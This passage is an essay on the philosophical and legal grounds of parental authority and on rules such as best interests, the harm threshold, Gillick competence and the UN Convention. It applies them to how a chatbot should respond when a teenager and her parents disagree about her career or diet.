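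Philosophers have traced parents' authority to the child's needs, the value of family life, a bond that predates government, and society's interest in variety. These accounts differ on whether parents may pass on a particular view of what makes a life good. An assistant would need a position on that before taking instructions from the pharmacists.

### Parents as the child's trustees

One account, which goes back at least to Locke, treats parents as trustees. They have authority because a child can't yet look after herself, and they hold it for her benefit, as a solicitor might manage an orphan's inheritance. In Shelley Burtt's version, which Swift quotes, parents' authority over children extends only as far as "making up the deficits that legitimate their subordination". On this view, a 14-year-old who can judge a novel but can't sign a lease needs an adult only for the lease.

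It is an odd sort of trust, because the child didn't choose her trustees and can't dismiss them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes the difficulties with a version in which parents choose what the child would choose if she could. Someone has to explain why these particular adults should represent her, someone else has to enforce the trust, and it is hard to know what she would choose. The gamer says she would choose gaming, her father says a more sensible version of her would choose pharmacy, and neither can check.

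Trustees could serve the child's interests instead. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* (1997) argues that courts should put the child's interests first and consider those of her parents or community only afterwards. Interests here differ from wishes but still depend on what a person wants from life. Someone who dreams of being a world-class sprinter has an interest in training hard even if she hates it. By that reasoning, the gamer's ambition only partly determines her interests. Parents wouldn't need a court's approval for everyday decisions, but a judge hearing a dispute couldn't decide it on the parents' viewpoint alone.

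Parents acting as trustees may pass on a conception of the good if it benefits the child. A religion might give her friends, a moral education and a place to belong. But Matthew Clayton (2013) points out in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* that if parents may promote a way of life because it is good for their child, their permission depends on the facts or the evidence, not on their sincere belief. If a career in pharmacy would make the girl miserable, her parents' confidence in it doesn't give them a right to press it on her.

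### What only a family can give

Swift developed his own theory with Harry Brighouse, and they start by asking why children should have parents at all. Officials could feed and clothe children in state homes, or a commune could share the work. In *Family Values*, they say they think children would then lose "familial relationship goods", the benefits that come only from a close relationship with an adult who is also in charge. A child learns self-control partly by copying people she loves and admires. Those people also have to be themselves with her. Swift doubts that a parent who consulted an official manual about what to cook and which bedtime story to read could win that kind of love.

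Adults also benefit from raising children. Swift thinks a society could reasonably refuse to let robots raise its children, even if they could do it as well as parents do, or slightly better. In his view, adults benefit from caring for a child's interests within a close relationship, not from producing an heir or a fellow believer, so parents get only the rights that the relationship requires.

Sarah Stroud thinks that adults' strong desire to raise children already creates a presumption in favour of letting them. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, Brighouse and Swift (2015) reply that wanting to do something is a weak claim when it means controlling another person. But Anca Gheaus thinks they concede too much to adults, because only a child's interests can justify a right to control that child's life.

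On this account, parents may share their values but may not use their authority to get a child to adopt them. A Christian father may take his daughter to church so that she knows what matters to him, and he may hope that she will come to believe, but Swift doesn't think this permits him to require weekly visits for many years. Parents do have a duty to instil honesty and respect for others, because a child owes these to other people. The pharmacists could show their daughter the shop, tell her why they love the work, and hope that she chooses it. If they noticed she had a gift for chemistry, they could encourage it for her sake, but they could not arrange her upbringing so that she would want to take over the shop.

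The distinction between sharing and steering depends on the parents' aims, and few parents keep the two separate. Swift accepts that a loving mother who thinks faith would benefit her child will nudge the child towards it. Brighouse and Swift acknowledge in *Family Values Reconsidered* that their views on how far parents may shape values are somewhat unclear. The distinction still works in clear cases. A mother who explains over dinner why she enjoys dispensing medicines is doing something different from one who confiscates her daughter's phone until the girl says she wants to be a pharmacist.

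### Authority that the state did not grant

Melissa Moschella, in *To Whom Do Children Belong?* (2016), argues that parents' authority comes before the state's, so the state has no right to reassign it. In her view, parents' relationship with the child they bring into the world gives them a duty of care that they can't fully hand over to anyone else, and they need authority to carry out that duty as their consciences direct. Her argument does not treat children as property. *Family and state in education*, a defence of parents' rights from the British think tank Civitas, also denies that parents own their children as they might own a car or a house, and holds that a civilised upbringing should lead children towards independence.

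William Galston argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that there are many worthwhile ways to live, that no single authority should rank them all, and that people need room to live by their own convictions, which he calls expressive liberty. For many parents, raising children in those convictions is part of living by them.

Moschella and Galston both argue that parents may deliberately pass on a particular conception of the good. The legal scholar Charles Fried put the claim more boldly, as a right "to form one’s child’s values, one’s child’s life plan" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *What’s so great about the family anyway?*, 2008).

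A parent's freedom to live by her faith covers her own prayers more easily than her daughter's. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* draws on the legal scholar James Dwyer, who separates decisions about one's own life, such as going to temple, from attempts to direct someone else's. Moschella can answer that she begins with a duty to the child, not with the parents' freedom. But her argument is mainly about who should decide when parents and the state disagree. Even if the state may not decide in the pharmacists' place, it doesn't follow that they may choose their daughter's career.

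### A guard against uniformity

Parents' authority might also benefit society even when parents have no special wisdom. If thousands of families raise children in different ways, one family's mistake harms few people, while a mistake in a national curriculum can affect every child. The Hedgehog Review (2021) describes a "logic of congruence", the demand that workplaces, churches and even friendships take on the egalitarian and individualist character of the liberal state, and places the family at the extreme end of that logic. *Moral Education in the Liberal State* argues that no single approach should have a monopoly in state-sponsored schools, and that reasonable citizens should have latitude to choose the worldview in which their children learn.

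This account lets parents pass on their own view of the good, and even relies on their doing so. But the benefit goes largely to other people, and a girl shouldn't have to become a pharmacist so that her town can keep its family businesses. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* cites two philosophers on this problem. Amy Gutmann argues that children can benefit from diversity only if they encounter ways of life different from their parents'. Will Kymlicka doubts that a benefit spread across society justifies sacrifices by particular people.

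A popular chatbot reaches many people, which is a good reason for its developer not to promote its own ideas about careers. It is a weaker reason to promote the parents' ideas, because the daughter's ambition also adds variety.

### Should parents enrol a child in a way of life?

Clayton thinks that letting parents pass on their religion conflicts with many liberals' belief that a government shouldn't promote a religion, even if that would improve its citizens' lives. People don't choose their state and can't easily avoid its force, so the state respects their independence only if it governs by principles they can accept whatever their religion. Children don't choose their parents either, and parents also make them do things and strongly affect their prospects.

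One objection is that a four-year-old has no considered convictions for her parents to override. Clayton answers that she will have convictions later, and may then reject what her parents did. Her parents can't predict what she will believe, because people who think freely about how to live end up disagreeing. If she rejects their religion, they will have made her serve ends she can't endorse. Since they can raise her well without enrolling her in their religion, they have a strong reason not to.

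Enrolment includes baptism and encouraging a child to pray or believe when the aim is to make her a member of the faith. Clayton objects to it even if the parents also equip her to leave the religion as an adult. His rule also applies to atheists who teach a young child to reject religion. It covers controversial ideals of occupation too, so the pharmacists have enrolled their daughter if they raised her to regard pharmacy as her calling.

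Teaching justice doesn't break the rule, because a person's claim to run her own life depends on her respecting other people's claims to run theirs. Parents may also encourage an activity that the child is drawn to, as long as they let her preferences and development guide them. They could drive the gamer to tournaments while watching for strain from the competition, but they couldn't aim to turn her into a gamer. Clayton accepts that parents who follow his rule will sometimes do less for their child's long-term flourishing than they could.

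*What Parents May Teach their Children* (Franklin-Hall, 2019) argues that nobody grows up without absorbing values from somewhere. Franklin-Hall has seen preschool children in Manhattan take an interest in whose apartment is bigger, because adults comment on size when they visit each other. Even if parents say nothing about money, their child will develop an attitude to it, which she may later reject. Parents can foresee this, so they share responsibility for how she turns out. Since reasonable people could object to any upbringing, Franklin-Hall concludes that they can't object to one merely because it included a doctrine.

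Franklin-Hall also doubts that parents can teach justice by itself. A child who has to share her sweets will soon ask why she must be fair when she doesn't want to be. Her parents can appeal to God or to human dignity, but either answer belongs to a larger view of life. They could tell her that reasonable people disagree about why we should be fair, though he thinks only an adolescent would find that answer very helpful.

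A childhood without shared values might also be worse. Swift, who agrees with much of Clayton's conclusion, thinks that parents who hid their faith would have to monitor themselves constantly and would be less warm with their child. Other critics worry that the child would grow up without knowing what it is like to be committed to anything. Clayton answers that she can learn commitment by trying to live justly, and that children don't need a doctrine to play or have adventures. *Perfectionism for children, anti-perfectionism for adults* challenges his starting point, arguing that four leading reasons against promoting a view of the good among adults don't apply to children.

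Franklin-Hall seems right that parents can't raise a child without passing on values, but some ways of doing so are fairer than others. A girl who learned to respect pharmacy by growing up above the shop can reconsider it fairly easily. That is harder if she has heard since infancy that leaving would break her father's heart. Franklin-Hall also warns against moulding a child to a rigid pattern that ignores her nature and inclinations. So the pharmacists may teach their daughter to admire their work, but they shouldn't make it painful for her to want something else.

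### What American courts protect

American constitutional law protects much of parents' authority from the state. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required most children aged 8 to 16 to attend public schools. The Court held that the law interfered unreasonably with parents' liberty to direct their children's upbringing, and wrote that a child is "not the mere creature of the State". It also accepted that states could require children to attend some school and could regulate schools.

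*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) concerned a Washington law that let anyone ask a court for visits with a child. Two grandparents wanted to see their granddaughters more often than the girls' mother would allow, and a judge ordered extra visits because he thought the girls would benefit. The Supreme Court sided with the mother. No opinion won a majority, but four justices said courts must presume that fit parents act in their children's best interests and must give special weight to the parents' decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wanted the children's own interests to count as well.

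In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents sued a Maryland school board that had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters and stopped letting parents withdraw their children from the lessons. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board must notify those parents of such lessons and let their children opt out while the case continued. Relying on *Yoder*, the majority held that the lessons burdened the parents' religious freedom by threatening to undermine the beliefs they wanted to pass on. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* describes an earlier case, *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), in which a federal appeals court ruled against parents who objected to school readers that they believed taught witchcraft and feminism.

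These cases limit governments and don't directly bind a private chatbot. If ChatGPT tells the pharmacist's daughter about other careers, it doesn't violate her parents' constitutional rights, though they might have claims under other laws. They would have a better constitutional argument if a public school made her use the chatbot in class. None of these cases required the Court to choose between a parent and a child who wanted different things. *Troxel* supports trusting fit parents over a judge, but it doesn't show how much say a 14-year-old should have over her own career.

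### Where the authority runs out

Under all four accounts, parents lose their claim to obedience if they abuse or seriously neglect a child. A trustee who harms the beneficiary has broken the trust, and a frightened child doesn't have the relationship that Brighouse and Swift value. For Moschella, parents' authority serves their duty to care for the child, so it can't justify cruelty. The value of diversity doesn't justify protecting a family's tradition of beating its children. Brighouse and Swift point out that societies already decide collectively which punishments, medical treatments and kinds of schooling parents may choose.

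The accounts differ more over education. A trustee may not deny a child the schooling she needs, whatever the family's traditions. Swift thinks that children should learn basic skills and also enough about other ways of life to see them as real options, and that schools should make up for what homes leave out. Moschella would leave most of these decisions to parents, and Galston would require mainly the skills needed to take part in the economy and public life. On the diversity account, children must learn enough about other ways of life to choose among them, because otherwise the account protects only variety between families.

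The most relevant limit for the pharmacists is on using a child for the parents' own ends. Swift compares four kinds of religious parent. The worst see their son only as another believer. Others love him but don't care whether he can think for himself. A third group try to protect his independence, but their convictions make it hard for him to disagree. The mildest make sure he can choose but, out of love, still sometimes steer him. Swift thinks all four overstep, but that a grown son could readily forgive the last two. Swift also lets parents have lives of their own, so they may take the family on holiday to places they want to see, and presumably run a shop that takes up most weekends.

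Moschella's account also rules out treating a child as a mere instrument, since parents owe her care for her own sake. The diversity account can't justify this limit without one of the other accounts, because a family that raises each generation to run its pharmacy adds to society's variety whether or not the children benefit.

The pharmacists probably have mixed motives. They may believe that their daughter would be secure and content in the trade, and they may also need someone to take over the shop so that they can retire. One test is whether they would be just as pleased if she became a hospital pharmacist in another city. If not, they are mostly thinking about the shop rather than her career, and being her parents gives them much less authority to insist that she take it over.

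### Can parents hand their authority to an AI?

Parents can lend some of their authority, as they do to Schroeder's swimming coach. But they can't lend more than they have, so they couldn't authorise an assistant to help them keep a child out of school. They also remain responsible for how the authority they lend is used, so parents who tell a chatbot to supervise their daughter's evenings and never check on it are poor trustees.

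A mother who forbids her daughter to use a chatbot is using her own authority over the household rather than delegating it, and her daughter knows whom to argue with. Such a ban is easy to defend when the girl is nine, but at 16 it may deprive her of a useful source of information. Her parents should then have a better reason for it than that the chatbot mentions other careers.

If parents let their daughter use a chatbot but set limits, the chatbot exercises some of their authority when it enforces those limits. They might rule out conversations after ten at night, or ask to see any email to the school before the chatbot helps her send it. With these rules, they restrict what she can do without telling her what to want. The chatbot should say that her parents made the rule, because otherwise she may think it disapproves of her plan and never raise the matter with them.

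Suppose instead that the parents tell the assistant to make her want to be a pharmacist. Swift's theory gives them little support. He protects spontaneous family life because children need it, but he argues that choosing a school is a planned decision, and that parents have no right to a school that directs a child towards their religion. Instructing a chatbot is just as deliberate. It also leaves out most of what makes a parent's enthusiasm valuable. The girl learns something about her father when he talks about a customer he helped, but not when a chatbot praises pharmacy because of a setting she doesn't know about.

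Moschella and Galston would be more sympathetic. If parents may choose a Catholic school or tutor, they should presumably be allowed to choose a Catholic chatbot. But a child at a Catholic school knows that it is Catholic, and can allow for that when a teacher tells her how to live. She can't do this with a chatbot that seems impartial while following her parents' instructions. The company can also refuse some instructions, just as a babysitter may agree to say grace before supper but refuse to tell the children that their unbelieving friends will go to hell.

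The pharmacists could reasonably ask the assistant to explain, when careers come up, why they hope their daughter will consider the shop. It should present this as their hope and mention that they would like to talk to her about it. It shouldn't make gaming sound worse than it is, or claim to have compared the two careers and found that pharmacy suits her better.

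## Which rule should decide when child and parent disagree?

Suppose the pharmacists forbid full-time training and their daughter asks the assistant to help her start anyway. Doctors and judges deal with such disagreements, mostly over medical treatment, and lawyers and ethicists have worked out rules for them. Depending on the rule, an outsider judges either whether the parents' decision is acceptable or whether the child can decide for herself. An assistant could try to follow these rules, though nobody wrote them for chatbots.

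### When outsiders may overrule parents

Family courts use the best interests standard to settle custody and adoption, and doctors use it to judge parents' choices about treatment. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book about making decisions for people who can't make their own, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock define it as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". Applying it means listing the options, weighing what each would do for the child, and choosing the best. An assistant that did this for the gamer would compare dropping science with keeping it and training in the evenings, and would probably recommend the second.

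Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, argues that the child's best interests are the wrong test for overruling parents. Parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a blood transfusion because they believe it would deny their child salvation. If they are right, refusing is best for the child, so a judge who weighs the child's interests has to choose whose view of the good to use. An assistant faces the same choice when it weighs gaming against pharmacy, and developers adopted deference partly to avoid it.

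People also don't expect parents to do what is best for a child all the time. Diekema puts his children at a small risk when he drives them to a coffee shop because he wants a coffee. Parents with several children can't do what is best for each of them at once, an objection that *Harm is all you need?* attributes to many critics. Loretta Kopelman, who defends the best-interests standard, says it doesn't require what is literally best, only that people focus on the child and choose wisely among the alternatives. Diekema replies that this is a different standard.

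He would still let the child's best interests guide the people making a decision, but he wants a harm threshold for overruling them. Outsiders may step in only when the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of imminent, serious and preventable harm, such as death, lasting damage to health or severe pain. The treatment the parents refused must be necessary and proven, and its benefits must clearly outweigh its burdens. There must be no less intrusive option that would prevent the harm and that the parents would accept. The authorities should also be ready to intervene in every similar case, and most parents should find the intervention reasonable.

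A child who needs insulin clearly meets these conditions. Colin Newmark, a Delaware boy with an aggressive lymphoma, was a harder case. Chemotherapy gave him a less than 40% chance of survival, and without it he would die. His parents, Christian Scientists, refused it, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld their decision because the treatment was dangerous and would probably fail. Diekema accepts that one could disagree with how the court weighed these factors, but thinks it considered the right ones. If parents could be allowed to refuse treatment when refusal meant certain death, the pharmacists' insistence on science is far below the threshold.

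Lynn Gillam, an Australian clinical ethicist, turned the same idea into a tool for hospitals. Her "zone of parental discretion" covers decisions that are not the best for the child but are good enough to leave to parents. *Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) discusses parents who don't want doctors to resuscitate a baby born at 24 weeks. Gillam counts a decision as harmful if one can predict with reasonable probability that it will significantly set back the child's interests. Clinicians should then ask whether they are "sure enough" that the decision is "bad enough" to override.

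Gillam also says we should compare realistic alternatives. If the doctors treat the baby against the parents' wishes, he may survive with disabilities and depend on parents who never wanted the treatment. The comparison is therefore between palliative care with the parents' support and intensive care without it. The gamer should compare her options in a similar way. She imagines training full time with a good computer and rides to tournaments, but she may get neither the computer nor the rides if her parents oppose the plan.

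The harm threshold has become so popular that some writers speak of a "harm consensus" (Saunders 2020), but it has critics. Diekema cites Mill in support of it, but Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, argues that Mill let society intervene when someone harms another person by failing in a duty to them, even if the harm isn't severe. Another worry is that small harms add up. *What's in It for the Kid?* points out that one poor decision may have no measurable effect, while several may matter.

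Diekema and Gillam both judge a decision mainly by its effect on the child and give little or no weight to the parents' reasons. Diekema would order a transfusion whether the parents objected on religious grounds or feared contaminated blood. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* describes a recent challenge from Moore and Caruso Brown, who think the reasons also matter ethically. An assistant that agreed with Moore and Caruso Brown would consider the pharmacists' motives, though it would have trouble finding out what they were.

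These rules also say little about the child's own opinion, perhaps because their writers had infants and young children in mind. In 2023, 17 American scholars, including Diekema and Kopelman, agreed on six recommendations for medical decisions about children. They gave parents wide discretion and reserved state intervention for cases where gentler measures had failed and the child faced serious imminent harm or lacked something basic. They also wanted adults to inform children and invite their views, as far as the children's development allowed. But Rotermund reports in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions* that the recommendations cover infancy to primary school, and that the scholars did not know whether the same recommendations would suit teenagers.

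### When a child can decide for herself

The leading English case on children's own decisions is about contraception. In 1980 the government told doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe it to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, challenged the guidance in court. In 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter. Lawyers and doctors call such a child Gillick competent.

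Lord Fraser, who was also in the majority, added that before prescribing, a doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents and should be satisfied that treatment is in her best interests. He also held that parents have rights over a child for the child's benefit, not their own. An assistant following this approach would find out whether the gamer understands what she would lose by dropping science, and would encourage her to talk to her parents before it helped. If she understood and still refused to tell them, it could go ahead only if it thought the plan was good for her, because Lord Fraser didn't treat Gillick competence as enough by itself.

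English courts have also given a competent child's refusal less authority than her consent. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia who had refused it, and held that a court could override even a competent minor. The same court confirmed this power in 2021, in a case about teenage Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood transfusions. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges in *Re W*, compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. A doctor needs only one consent, from either a competent minor or a parent. This rule works for deciding whether a doctor may treat someone, but it is less useful to an assistant facing two incompatible plans, because the girl could authorise one and her parents the other.

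Under Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale, a person needs more competence to make a decision when more is at stake. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, give the example of a patient who needs little competence to choose between two similar antibiotics but much more to refuse life support. Like the research on maturity, the scale supports judging each part of the gamer's plan separately.

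Berens and Kim reviewed 41 articles and books on this idea and found that 22 supported it. Another 12 held that the required ability should stay the same and only the evidence for it should increase with the risk. Seven supported neither view. On the majority's view, the gamer has to reason better to drop science than to enter a tournament. On the alternative view, she needs the same ability for both, but the assistant must be surer that she has it. The psychiatrist Alec Buchanan (2004) similarly argues in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* that doctors are stricter about serious decisions because people want more room for error when a mistake would do more harm.

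The alternative view seems better for chatbots, which often know little about their users. An assistant that is unsure whether the girl understands the odds can ask her to explain them. It doesn't have to hold her reasoning to a higher standard than a 30-year-old's.

Critics of the sliding scale object that a person could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. They also worry that an assessor who dislikes a choice can call it risky and raise the standard until the patient fails. Some evidence supports this worry. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* cites a study in which doctors and researchers tended to judge children competent when the children's decisions matched the adults' own ideas of what was best. *Adolescent Patients and the Clinical Decision About Their Health* adds that doctors rarely examine an adolescent's understanding if she agrees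 with them. An AI assistant could have the same bias when judging whether a child is competent to decide.

Calling a decision risky also requires a way to measure risk, and *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* says that researchers have not yet defined levels of risk well. For medical decisions, they can at least start from survival rates. Nobody has a comparable figure for what a 14-year-old loses by giving up chemistry, and her parents would probably consider the loss greater than she would.

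### The UN Convention and the digital environment

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) combines concern for a child's welfare with respect for her opinions. Article 3 makes her best interests "a primary consideration" in actions concerning her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The word "a" allows other considerations to count as well. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a 2026 article on vaccination, misquotes the phrase as "the primary consideration", which would be a stricter rule.

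Under Article 5, governments must respect parents' right and duty to guide their child in exercising her rights. The guidance has to fit her evolving capacities, so parents should direct her less as she becomes more able. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. It does not give her the final decision, so a parent or judge can take the gamer's views seriously and still say no.

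The Convention predates the web, so in 2021 the UN committee that monitors it published General Comment 25 on how governments should apply it to the digital environment. The committee wants children's best interests to be a primary consideration in how people design, manage and regulate digital services. It expects parents to balance protection against a child's growing independence, and warns that monitoring software can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also says governments should ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions, or to limit their opportunities. That passage mostly concerns manipulation and freedom of thought, so the committee presumably didn't mean to rule out a chatbot that encourages a child to finish her homework, although the literal wording would.

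The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds the governments that have ratified it, not companies, and the general comments on it are only guidance. The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member that has not ratified it, so the US government has no duty to apply it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers could still adopt its principles voluntarily, and countries that have ratified it can write those principles into laws that American companies must follow there.

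### Three requests under each rule

The rules are easier to compare when applied to particular requests. The gamer's parents forbid her to drop science and train full time. A 16-year-old wants help keeping a vegetarian diet, which her parents oppose because they think she needs meat and don't want to cook two dinners. A plumber asks his 10-year-old son's assistant to steer the boy towards the family business by praising plumbing whenever the boy talks about the future and sounding doubtful about other jobs.

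| Rule | The gamer, 14 | The vegetarian, 16 | The plumber's son, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Probably keep science and train in the evenings | Help her eat well without meat | Let him learn about many jobs, including plumbing |
| Harm threshold | Her parents' decision stands | Her parents' decision stands, unless her health is at serious risk | The father may encourage him, but nobody has to help |
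| Zone of parental discretion | Her parents' decision stands; look for a plan they would support | Her parents' decision stands; look for meals the family can share | Encouragement is acceptable, but years of pressure may not be |
| Gillick competence | She can decide if she understands what she would lose and the plan is good for her | She can probably decide | He is too young to decide, and his father must act for his benefit |
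| Sliding scale | She can enter a tournament, but needs more competence to drop science | She can probably decide, unless she is losing weight | He has made no decision to assess |
| UN Convention | Give her view weight alongside her parents' guidance | Give her view a lot of weight | His father may guide him openly; hidden steering is hard to justify |

In the vegetarian's case, the rules lead to much the same help. A well-planned vegetarian diet can meet a teenager's needs, so the assistant can explain where she will get iron, protein and vitamin B12. Under the harm threshold, her parents' decision stands and nobody may force them to buy foods such as lentils, but the assistant may still tell their daughter about them. It might suggest that she cook for the family twice a week, which would deal with the complaint about two dinners. Under every rule, it should become more careful if she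 mentions losing weight or skipping meals, because a restrictive diet can hide an eating disorder.

Diekema was writing about the state, which can have a child medically treated over her parents' objections. A chatbot that gives a child information takes no power away from her parents. It comes closer to overruling them if it helps her deceive them, or writes to her school on her behalf about a choice they have forbidden. A developer whose chatbot refused to discuss anything parents disliked until the child was in serious danger would be applying the harm threshold to a kind of help it was never meant to restrict.

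The plumber's case shows the opposite mistake. He can praise his trade at dinner every night without coming near the harm threshold, so outsiders should leave him alone. But the assistant can tolerate what a father does without doing it for him, so it can refuse to steer the boy in secret, just as it could refuse the pharmacists. If the plumber mainly wants a successor, Taylor's version of Mill gives the assistant another reason to refuse, because the father may be failing in a duty to his son even if the harm is moderate.

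Gillick competence and the sliding scale are little help here, because the boy hasn't chosen anything. An assistant with only those rules might conclude that because a 10-year-old can't decide on a career, his father may decide how the assistant talks to him. It would do better to treat the boy's incompetence as a reason for caution, since he is less likely to notice that someone is steering him.

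The rules conflict most in the gamer's case. Her parents' insistence on science is well within the zone of parental discretion, but she may also understand exactly what she wants to give up. If she does, neither the zone nor Gillick competence settles who should decide. An English court would turn to her best interests, which again raises the question of whose values to use. Under the Convention, an adult would weigh her views against her parents' guidance, but the Convention doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

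An assistant may not have to pick one rule for every purpose. Diekema, in *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making*, describes the rules as working alongside one another, with the zone covering choices between the best and the intolerable. An assistant could likewise use best interests when it gives advice, check the girl's understanding before it helps with a risky step, and treat serious harm as a reason to look for help outside the family. That would settle much of what it does for her, but if she understands the risks and still wants help writing to the school against her parents' wishes, the assistant has to decide whether to follow her or her parents.

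### What a doctor or judge has that a chatbot lacks

The family doctor of a girl who wants to be vegetarian may have known her since she was a baby. The doctor can weigh her, notice that she looks tired, and remember that her sister had an eating disorder. A chatbot has only what she types. If she says that her parents won't let her be vegetarian, it can't tell whether they have banned vegetables for dinner or asked her to see a dietitian first.

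Doctors can also talk to the parents. Gillam wants clinicians to ask parents about their fears and past experiences and correct any misunderstandings before anyone considers overruling them. A judge hears evidence from both sides, and each can respond to the other. The gamer's chatbot usually has only her account. In the plumber's case, it has only the father's, and the person with most to lose may not know about the request.

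An assistant could partly make up for this by asking the gamer to give her father's best argument, or by offering to help the two of them compare plans in a shared conversation. But hearing both sides fairly depends on knowing who is speaking, and a chatbot may not be able to tell whether the father has joined or his daughter is typing for him. Some children also have good reasons not to involve a parent. A girl who is afraid of her father shouldn't have to invite him into the conversation to get help.

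Accountability is harder to provide. A judge gives reasons, and the losing side may be able to appeal. A doctor can lose her licence, and she can't legitimately overrule parents on her own. According to *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a clinician who thinks a parent's choice is harmful has to go through child-protection agencies, the courts or another public institution. If a chatbot decides that a girl is mature enough to ignore her parents, they may never find out, and they have no one to appeal to. They may be able to sue the company, but only after something has gone wrong, and most bad career advice would never reach a court.

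Hospitals can take their time over many disputes. Children's Mercy's *Pediatric Bioethics*, a 2026 summary of guidance on parents who request treatment that may not help, recommends gathering more information, getting second opinions and consulting an ethics committee. The hospital may also use temporary measures during the disagreement, and parents should be able to appeal. A conversation with a chatbot may last ten minutes, but the gamer's decision isn't urgent, and Diekema's own advice about harm that isn't imminent is to postpone intervention and keep talking to the parents. The assistant can suggest that she put off her decision and keep talking to her parents. It can't make sure that they talk, and it won't learn how the talk went unless she comes back and tells it.

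A developer does have some advantages. Diekema wanted the authorities to treat similar cases alike and to act only in ways that most parents would find reasonable. One doctor may be strict and another lenient, but a company can test how its assistant answers a thousand similar requests. It can also publish the rule and let parents and teenagers criticise it. However, a published rule is less useful if the assistant applies it to a one-sided account, and a bad rule does more harm when it is applied consistently.

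The comparison with doctors and judges can also overstate the assistant's role. When a 16-year-old wants to stop eating meat, she and her parents argue and eventually reach an arrangement without going to court. In most such families, an assistant doesn't need to decide who is right, because the people who know each other best are still negotiating. It can help the daughter explain what she wants and understand what her parents are worried about.

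### Letting a teenager's say grow by degrees

Increasing children's independence at fixed ages avoids the need to assess each child. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* takes 12 as the age at which children can consent to medical research themselves. A fixed age prevents an assessor from calling a child immature because she disagrees with him. But if an assistant gave users more say at 13 and again at 16, the gamer would get the same treatment as every other 14-year-old, however well she understood her plan.

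*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a 2026 synthesis covering ages 13 to 18, proposes "calibrated autonomy", which combines graduated protections, defaults suited to a young person's stage of development, and designs that build skills. It starts from children's rights, including respect for their evolving capacities, and accepts that adolescents already have meaningful agency. The synthesis draws on consultations with experts, companies and young people, a two-day workshop, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025.

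The emphasis on skills has some experimental support. The synthesis cites a field experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version with guardrails that gave hints reduced this harm. Mathematics practice is very different from a family argument, but the finding suggests that an assistant helping the gamer rehearse what she will say to her father should let her work out her own answers instead of writing her a speech.

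But calibrated autonomy is incomplete as a rule for settling conflicts. The synthesis does not specify what should change between ages 13 and 17, and it lists calibration by developmental stage among the questions that still need research. Most of its firm limits concern how an AI relates to a teenager. The AI should not act as a romantic partner, claim that only it understands her, or agree with everything she says.

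In the workshop, for example, participants wrote two replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous friend. Both gave nearly the same practical advice, but one added warm emotional language and an invented story about the AI's own youth. Participants judged that version riskier. They were probably right, but choosing the plainer style doesn't determine whether an assistant should help the gamer contact her school.

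The synthesis also recommends conservative behaviour when an AI has little context. That is good advice when a teenager may be in danger, but in a family dispute it isn't obvious which response is conservative. If the assistant won't discuss leaving science until the parents agree, it gives them a veto. A better reading would have the assistant keep answering her questions and be conservative only about steps that are hard to reverse.

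The synthesis acknowledges that it rests on expert judgement and doesn't prove what any design does to teenagers over the long term, that young people did not yet have a built-in role in its methods and decisions, and that Western assumptions about autonomy may not apply everywhere. These are serious limits for a proposal about how much say a teenager should have. In some families, everyone has a say in a child's choice of career, and a daughter may agree that they should. An assistant that treated every step away from her parents as progress would be pushing her towards someone else's idea of growing up.

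A developer could make the proposal more precise by starting with age and adjusting for the decision and for what a particular teenager understands. If passing a short quiz unlocked more help, students would quickly share the answers, so it would be better for the assistant to explain the odds and ask the gamer to say, in her own words, what would happen if she got injured or wanted to return to science. If she couldn't, it could explain that part again. She would learn something either way, and the assistant would have a better idea of how cautiously to treat her next request.

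## What rules have AI companies written for users under 18?

OpenAI's rules for teenagers depend only on age and apply to everyone from 13 to 17, so a 17-year-old who can explain every risk of her plan gets the same treatment as a 13-year-old who can't. Other companies exclude minors or let a parent decide whether a child may use the service. All of these rules divide authority among the company, the parents and the child, but mainly for dangerous requests. The gamer's request is contentious but not dangerous, so usually only a general rule applies to it.

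### OpenAI's order of priorities

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI's principles of privacy, freedom, and teen safety conflict. He wanted conversations with an AI to have legal protection like that for talks with doctors and lawyers, and he wanted adults to use ChatGPT as they liked within broad limits of safety. For teenagers, he ranked safety above privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and it would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

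This ranking applies only when safety is at stake. Altman did not say whether a teenager's freedom outranks her parents' wishes when nobody is in danger, as in the case of the gamer and her parents.

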